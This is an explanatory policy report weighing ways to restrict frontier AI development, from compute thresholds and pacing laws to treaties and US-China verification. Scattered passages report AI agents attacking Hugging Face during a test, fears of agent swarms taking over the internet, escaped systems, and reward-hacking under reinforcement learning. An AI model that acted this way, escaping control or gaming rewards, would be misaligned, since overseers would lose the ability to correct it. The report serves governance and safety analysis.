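How much weight to give future generations is a moral judgment, although surveys can show what people think. Participants in the online discussion disagree even about what people think. One cites research by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another points to governments that plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years.

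Two further inputs have a large effect but hardly any evidence behind them. One is how much longer superintelligence would let people live. With γ at 2, halving the death rate raises Jones's acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, but the treatments that would halve it haven't been invented, so no trial can test them. The other is how much safer a year of delay, or a dollar of research, would make the launch. Under Bostrom's formula with today's actual death rate, a government that puts the risk at 20% should wait until it is near 6% if it expects each year of delay to cut the risk by a tenth, but should launch immediately if it expects a cut of only a hundredth. How much a year of delay would cut the risk depends largely on what developers have to do during it.

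## Which restrictions buy the most safety for their cost?

A year of delay makes AI safer only if developers spend it on safety, and only some restrictions make them do that. Restrictions also differ in what an inspector has to see and in how much useful AI the public gives up. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, whether or not people survive it.

### Choosing a trigger

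Mild restrictions usually apply only to models above some threshold. The simplest threshold is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company knows roughly how much compute it will need before training starts, and large data centres are hard to hide, so a regulator can intervene before the model exists.

A compute threshold becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish warns that a rule starting at 10²⁶ could therefore miss some very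 capable models, and says that relying on this figure left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. A regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to match will catch more and more harmless models. Compute is therefore a poor measure of which models are dangerous, though it is still a good way to choose which companies to inspect.

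OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting limits on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of its training. This measure takes some account of better algorithms. Companies would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures from his test of the idea against past models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that leaves the loss unchanged. A limit set between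 the losses of GPT-4.5 (0.876) and o3 (0.902) would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher on the index, 149 against 137.

Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who broadly welcomes the proposal, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies train on different data and split text into units differently.

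The remaining choice is to test the finished model's capabilities directly. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but the company has to build the model first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any release. A capability threshold therefore has to apply to what companies do with a model internally, and the regulator also needs a compute threshold or something like it to know where to look.

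### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Today's models are good subjects for safety research, so he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes legislation instead.

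Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the rules Amodei proposes. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except through safety work. They also could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei leaves those thresholds to an expert agency and suggests no values, so nobody can yet say how strict the law would be.

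The waiting period would sacrifice little, because customers could use the new model during it. How much time it would gain depends on how many generations of models are still to come. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more would be enough to reach dangerous capability. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei hopes for. But developers could keep working with the previous model during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, or 12 weeks over six generations, and Häggström is astonished at how little that is.

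Mowshowitz supports most of the package but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that such a company could easily game a mandatory risk report, and that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The power to block a model would matter more than any number of reports, provided the regulator were willing to use it against some of the country's most valuable companies.

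### Four ways to pace a company

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, goes further. It wants governments to begin aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, each with example numbers.

| Option | Example | What auditors must establish | Main weakness |
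|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | No compute trains or improves models | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each share of compute is doing | Most of the added time comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Lag | Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | Which model is doing what work | The line between research and other work is unclear |
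| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | Companies will put pressure on the assessors |

The publication requirement is meant to make the safety floor enforceable. Most research improves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to classify it. A company that has to publish the results has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because it would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. But the requirement may also make the safety work less useful, since companies won't want to use their best secret methods in it. The group therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

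A floor of 25% would be a large change. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research compute to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The proposed floor applies to all of the company's compute, not just the part used for research.

By November, two members of the group had turned the idea into a simpler cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of their compute and use no more than 15% of it for capability research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think the delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and that the time would have to be used to put a more durable policy in place.

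In a fuller version, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company capped at 15% might really be using 21%. But research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. If it rises with the square root, a common simplification, the extra 40% of compute would make research about 18% faster, and the cap would still achieve most of the intended slowdown.

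The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if regulators can run it well, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer, including cheap measures that cause no delay. But in its example, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group contrasts the cap with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Aviation regulators can also work from accident records and tests of parts. A cap's effectiveness depends on how accurately assessors can measure risk, and nobody has shown that they can tell a 1% monthly risk of losing control from a 0.1% risk.

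### The draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop frontier development. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Anthropic now wants regulation to begin, and would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

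States would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency in advance and hand over the training code. The agency could halt a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the agency's council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

To enforce this, the agency would monitor chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at their theoretical peak, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The monitoring limit should therefore work fairly well for enforcing the ban on large training runs. It would work less well for the ban on further training of existing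 models, because the same chips could reach that ban's limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Someone with a copy of an existing model and an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban within a few months.

Better algorithms would undermine these numbers too. If scientists kept finding ways to train capable models with less computation, 16 chips would eventually be enough. This is a strong reason for the draft's most intrusive part, a ban on some AI research. But the ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because researchers can develop an algorithm on a whiteboard. The agency could also respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for 30 days.

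The drafters call their numbers guesses and don't estimate the treaty's cost. It would clearly cost much more than any pacing proposal, because the public would get no new general-purpose frontier models while it lasted. The higher cost makes sense only if, as the drafters believe, slower development would still end in disaster.

### When slowing down adds risk

The Texas A&M economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has modelled what a year of well-used time might achieve. In the model, a company divides its compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month, is

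(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly hazard from having a model of the current capability in the world, which continues even if development stops. The second term, *kv*, is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model, where *k* is the danger per unit of capability gained and *v* is the number of units gained per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

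An invented example shows how slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the current model adds 0.01 of hazard a month, and the advance to the next capability level adds 0.1 in total, however long it takes. If the advance takes ten months, the hazards add up to 0.2, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months, they add up to 0.3, or a 26% chance, because people live with the current model for longer. The slower path is safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to offset the added hazard. If they halved all the hazards along the slower path, the chance would be 14%.

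Gan finds the same effect when applying the model to the AI Futures Project's proposals. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and a lag on research models would raise it by 17. An early one-year pause would lower it by nearly 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. That helps only if each step is no more dangerous when rushed, which is doubtful. The AI Futures Project worries about this kind of rush if an international agreement collapses and leaves companies with a lot of unused compute.

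How much safety a pause adds also depends on its timing. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause devoted partly to safety works best at the beginning, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. Waiting is better if stronger models make the research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way. Even then, pausing after nine months cuts the risk by only slightly more than pausing at once, 48 points compared with 45.

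### Seventeen months of research in thirty

A regulator may want to promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind schedule. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises, using a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's figures. In this scenario, going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline adds 12 months, roughly the time the Project thinks a rival would need to catch up, for a total of 30 months.

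Without any safety knowledge, the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month just by existing. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The hazard is therefore 57 times the ceiling, and researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the researchers would need at least 17.2 months.

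If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 17.2 months, which fits within 30. If it were less than 57% as productive (17.2 divided by 30), they would take too long and no rule could meet both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for example, they would take more than 34 months. Money can't speed up learning much. Raising the share of compute for safety from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast in the scenario, because extra compute brings diminishing returns and some learning doesn't depend on it.

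The 17.2 months leave no compute for developing the final model, so Gan also constructs a plan a company could follow. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year later. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

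Under the stricter plan, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this plan would reduce the risk of losing control of AI to 2%, while a cheaper plan would cost 4.1% of the value of services and leave the risk at 8%. The extra six-point reduction therefore costs about 9% of five years of services. By Jones's figures from the previous section, that is well worth the cost. At $100,000 for each percentage point of extinction risk, six points are worth $600,000 to an American, while the lost services would come to about $38,000 per person even if AI services were worth as much as today's entire GDP. This comparison treats loss of control as being as bad as extinction and leaves out patients who would die waiting for AI-assisted medicine.

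The 13% is also low partly because most of the services arrive late. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months over the five years, a thousandfold increase, so more than nine-tenths of the value comes after the second year. If growth slowed, the early losses would be a larger share of the total. Even under the cheaper plan, customers lose about half the value over the first two years.

The larger problem is that the results follow from one group's judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example", along with an estimate that its risk cap would reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan treats the cap as equivalent to a one-year pause and calculates that, to produce that reduction, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes.

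If the full-speed risk were 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers, the same equations and ceiling would give a final-model hazard of about twice the limit instead of 57 times. A little over three months of pure safety research would then meet the minimum.

Comparing rules under different assumptions is more useful to a government that distrusts all these numbers. Gan tries ten versions of how safety research might work and adjusts each rule to cause about a year's delay. In every version, the risk with full-speed development is 75%.

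| Rule | Smallest benefit | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Compute floors | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Lag on research models | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

The ceiling produces both the best and the worst result. It takes effect late, when the hazard is already high, so the company may spend its extra months with a dangerous model and learn too little during that time. Rules that move compute early into safety research reduce the risk in all ten versions, which is a good reason to prefer them under deep uncertainty. Auditors can also check how a company uses its compute more easily than measure the risk of catastrophe. The comparison doesn't show that these rules would be enough, and it assumes that companies obey them.

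### A cap or a charge?

A government could also charge companies for the compute they use in capability research and let them decide how much to buy. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares charges with caps. A charge fixes the cost of each unit, but the government can't be sure how much companies will buy. It would know the quantity under a cap, but not the cost.

Suppose the value to companies of one more unit of research compute starts at either 120 or 80 and falls by 1 with every unit they use. The government doesn't know which starting value is right. If each unit does 50 of harm to society, the best quantity is 70 units in the first case and 30 in the second. A charge of 50 per unit produces the right quantity in both cases, because companies stop buying when the next unit is worth less than the charge. A cap of 50 units is 20 too low in the first case and 20 too high in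 the second, and wastes 200 in either case.

Now suppose that using up to 50 units of compute does no harm, but using more causes a disaster costing 5,000. A cap of 50 units always prevents the disaster, while a charge of 50 per unit fails to prevent it when demand is high. Raising the charge to 70 would prevent it, but when demand is low, companies would use only 10 units when 50 would have been safe, wasting 2,000. A cap therefore works better than a charge when harm rises steeply near the limit and the government knows roughly where that happens.

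Nobody knows where the tipping point is for AI. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each extra unit would bring a 1% chance of losing 5,000. The expected harm would be 50 per unit, as in the first case, and a charge would again be better than a cap. The argument for a cap depends on evidence that danger rises sharply within a fairly narrow range. This is an assumption in Gan's scenario, where three-quarters of the full-speed danger comes in the last three months.

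felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on research compute, to guard against sudden dangers such as misalignment, with a tax below the cap that rises with use, for harms that grow more smoothly. This is sensible if the cap is generous, because the tax would ordinarily discourage the least valuable research and the cap would matter only if companies turned out to be willing to pay almost anything to get ahead.

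### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who rejected catastrophe probabilities as a basis for policy, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to transform society gradually, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. If they are right, a model that outperforms every expert doesn't become 57 times too dangerous within months, and delay would achieve far less than it does in Gan's scenario.

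Restriction mainly makes a disaster less likely, while resilience mainly limits the damage. For many harms, reducing the likelihood or the damage by the same proportion is equally valuable. Halving the losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, through better-maintained software and reliable backups, is worth as much as halving the number of attacks. Vaccines and disease surveillance would limit an engineered epidemic, and would be useful against a natural one even if the fears about AI proved groundless. A government can justify such measures without estimating the probability of catastrophe, and customers don't have to give up any AI services.

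Resilience can also help against the early stages of a loss of control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Such a swarm would spread less easily among well-defended computers. But stronger defences elsewhere do little to stop a system that already has access to its developer's computers, and backups are no use if people can't regain enough control to restore them. Resilience therefore protects well against misuse and limited accidents, partly against the spread of an escaped system, and hardly at all against a permanent loss of control. Repairing old hospital and power-company software could also take years.

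A government could make one policy serve both aims. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. Once AI crossed a threshold, companies would have an incentive to move compute and staff from the dangerous research to new applications, safety or societal resilience. Until then, the policy would cost little. It would still depend on someone recognising the threshold in time, and on companies being answerable to the government that set it. But any hospitals and power grids it helped defend would be safer from all models, including those from countries that never accept a restriction.

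## Does restriction still pay if other states do not join?

A government can bind only the companies within its reach. If it acts alone in restricting frontier development, the work may move to another country, and a rival that continues may take the lead. A system that escapes control abroad can also do damage at home, because AI agents can reach their targets over the internet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of control over AI, or a failure on a similar scale.

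How much work would move abroad depends on which country restricts it. If Britain alone banned the research, a company could do it in California. An American restriction would be harder to escape, because frontier development needs huge numbers of chips and the US government already controls where many of them go. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said the same week that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Trump wants to keep the industry at home, but a government could use the same power to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid a restriction.

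One country's restraint on AI may also slow the others, because developers who are behind learn from those in front. Coal may work the other way, since when one country burns less, the price falls and its neighbours may burn more. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese AI progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

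### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead, and that a follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are the group's own judgments. Trump claims a bigger lead over China, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Catching up takes longer than the lead itself because a follower that has nearly drawn level has little left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model from the previous section to two countries and gives a formula for the time:

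*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *u* is the ratio of copied progress to its own research when the leader stops. If a follower is six months behind and copies four-fifths of its progress, *u* is 4 and δ is about 0.133, so it takes 12 months to catch up. If Trump is right that the lead is a year, catching up takes two years, provided copying supplies the same share of progress. An official who believes the lead is long therefore has less reason to fear a short pause.

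The full model also includes growing compute and AI that speeds up its own development. It starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, with a 75% chance that the leader's development alone causes a catastrophe if it proceeds at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down. A leader that halts can stay ahead for 12 months.

Whether that pause makes the world much safer depends on what happens when the leader finishes, meaning it builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one version, the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. In the other, the follower's development continues and stays dangerous until the follower finishes too. The table gives the chance of catastrophe worldwide.

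| Policy | First to finish ends all danger | Follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader moves compute from customers to safety (25% share) | 57% | 99% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

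In the optimistic version, the leader gains nearly as much from pausing alone for a year as from a joint pause of the same length, which leaves a 27% risk. The follower's cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. In the pessimistic version, a year's pause by the leader achieves very little, and the follower's own safety practices matter much more. If the follower learned as much about safety as the leader normally does, the risk would fall from 94% to 62%. If it instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own, the risk would fall to 47%. A country that restrains itself alone therefore has a strong reason to give away its safety research.

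The monthly cap raises the risk from 80% to 97% in the optimistic version and leaves it at 99% in the pessimistic one. When Gan ignores the follower, the cap does lower the risk from the leader's own systems. But because it takes effect late, the follower catches up when both countries' models are already dangerous. Moving compute from customers to safety does not shorten the lead, since capability research continues at full speed. A government acting alone therefore has good reason to choose a safety requirement or a short early pause over a rule that takes effect late.

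These percentages rest on the same guesswork as the 75%. The optimistic column also assumes that whoever finishes first can eliminate the danger from everyone else. That prospect would alarm rivals and might make them less willing to let the leader finish without interference.

### The case against going first

US officials argue that leading China in AI keeps Americans safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. After the September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way.

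There is a serious argument against restricting alone. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes the hoped-for benefit of superintelligence as a strategic advantage that no rival could match. If superintelligence did bring that advantage, a country that fell behind at the wrong moment might never recover. A defender against cyberattacks also needs models at least as good as the attacker's.

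But the argument covers only the danger from other people's AI. A longer lead would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents belonged to a leading American company. Racing also gives rivals more to copy. In Gan's example, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, so a faster American frontier would soon lead to stronger models in China too. Washington could lengthen the lead without speeding up. If better security at the laboratories halved the rate of copying, the follower would take about 15 months to catch up. If chip controls halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, as they might, it would take about 13 months. Gan doesn't estimate how feasible either would be or what it would cost.

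### A promise with a condition

A government can avoid the worst of this problem by promising to stop only if its rival stops too. Gan illustrates the choice with a simple table, using invented values for survival, control over the future and the cost of development. Each entry is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

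Each country gets a higher payoff from advancing whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. A country that pauses unconditionally gets only 0.6 if its rival advances. If it makes its pause conditional on the rival pausing too, it gets 2.5 if the rival joins and 1.0 if the rival refuses. This condition protects a government only if it can tell what its rival is doing, because the rival could get 3.2 by promising to pause and secretly advancing.

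Restrictions can also be conditional on the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This addresses the objection that a pause now is premature, but it doesn't reassure a government worried about a country outside the treaty. A treaty could make its restrictions depend on both the danger and what other states do.

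Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. This is compatible with a conditional promise if the first step has a time limit. On Gan's figures, a leader that paused for six months while negotiating would still have about six months before the follower caught up.

A rival state might accept restrictions because losing control of AI would hurt it too. Kokotajlo argues that an uncontrolled AI would threaten its owner far more than nuclear weapons do. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control, though it concedes that the last is the most debated. The common measures it lists are mostly tests before release and rules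 on reporting incidents, which are much easier to accept than a halt in development.

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. A country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own development. The payoffs above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race. If the risk is 80%, as in Gan's main scenario, the leader would do better to stay paused even after catching its rival cheating, so the threat would not deter a rival that knew this. About six months of joint safety research reduces the risk enough to make the threat credible. So the governments that most need an agreement might be unable to enforce one at first.

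### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries stop developing stronger models but keep building data centres, the gap between their models stays the same. But the follower could close it faster the longer the pause lasts, because a secret project started later has more compute. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to pass the leader, while one that started two years later would need less than six.

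Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a country that cheats. With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if it succeeds, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to lower the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for honest cooperation. But maintaining that chance takes more intensive monitoring as the time shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 instead of 1.0) and won't spend more than that on monitoring.

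| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than keep the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start the agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement could last only 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

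More safety research extends the time the agreement can last, because it makes cooperation more valuable. If the follower matched the leader's safety programme and inspectors could verify this, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

Similar rivals find it harder to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them could begin at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. Chip controls might therefore make an agreement easier to reach by keeping the countries unequal, although a government that feels held back may be less willing to sign.

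The exact dates mean little, since Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The more reliable finding is that a pause becomes easier to break if compute keeps growing. The example also sets a low standard for success, since a cheat has only a 32% chance of being caught. Raising that to 90% at the start would cost each country about 5.2, three and a half times what it gains from the agreement.

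Overtaking a leader that has paused may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example in a cyberwar.

### What verification would involve

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed recent proposal for such an agreement. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train AI only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did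 happen, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

The equipment looks affordable. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. If all of that went into data centres, monitoring would add about $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year. The hardware and monitoring figures are the proposers' own estimates, and engineers still have to develop and prove some of the devices.

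According to the summary, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is also in large data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. The second claim is probably right while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause a covert project would only have to overtake a frontier that has stopped. In Gan's example, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, yet it catches up with a halted leader within a year, mostly by copying. Published research would make copying easier.

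Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Chatham House thinks China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It also sees no incentive for the United States, which can regulate at home, to bind itself by treaty. Inspectors who only counted chips and measured their use would need less access but would learn less about what the chips were doing. Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not what a country loses by revealing its secrets, so the feasible level of inspection could be lower than the example suggests.

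### How restraint can backfire

A government could overcome these obstacles and still do harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) supports giving humanity the option to slow down. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that anyone who admits that survival might require restraint, yet rules restraint out, is in effect planning to die if it proves necessary. The essay also describes how restraint can go wrong.

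Better algorithms are the hardest problem to solve, as they are for the draft treaty, because they increase what can be done with any compute that inspectors miss. Gan's example leaves this out and includes only the time saved by compute. Continued secret research into algorithms would shorten the time further.

Carlsmith also thinks a simple halt is easier to design than an agreement that lets development resume once it is safe. Under such an agreement, somebody would have to evaluate and approve the next system, which might require countries to share algorithms and other secrets. A halt without this procedure could work for a while, but if it began to fail, governments would need the procedure quickly.

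An international body with that authority could concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Plan A is meant to avoid this by leaving each country to regulate its own companies and by letting others catch up with the frontier. But letting others catch up conflicts with Gan's result, because rivals that have caught up can break out faster. An agreement that spreads power widely would therefore need better monitoring than one that preserves a clear leader.

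Restraint can let authoritarian governments gain an advantage, which is close to the US officials' objection. A badly judged restriction might also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. When a pause ends, the progress it held back can arrive all at once, leaving society no time to adapt.

Kokotajlo proposes that, if the agreement suddenly collapses, states destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could race faster than before. This would reduce the added danger if both sides did it. But a government that had just caught its rival cheating would have a strong reason to keep its own data centres.

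### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their written commitments are modest. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced in a fact sheet a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry published the same two points, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment*.

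Neither document limits what anyone may build. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for permanent human control, but it mentions no limit on development and no rule for military AI. The White House had not published its own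 account when CNA reported on the meeting.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or date, according to KJZZ. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump had also repeated his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

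The incident channel could still be useful if an AI system escaped and attacked targets in the other country, because a quick warning might stop that government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel would do much less to support a pause, because a government secretly developing stronger models would not use it to report itself.

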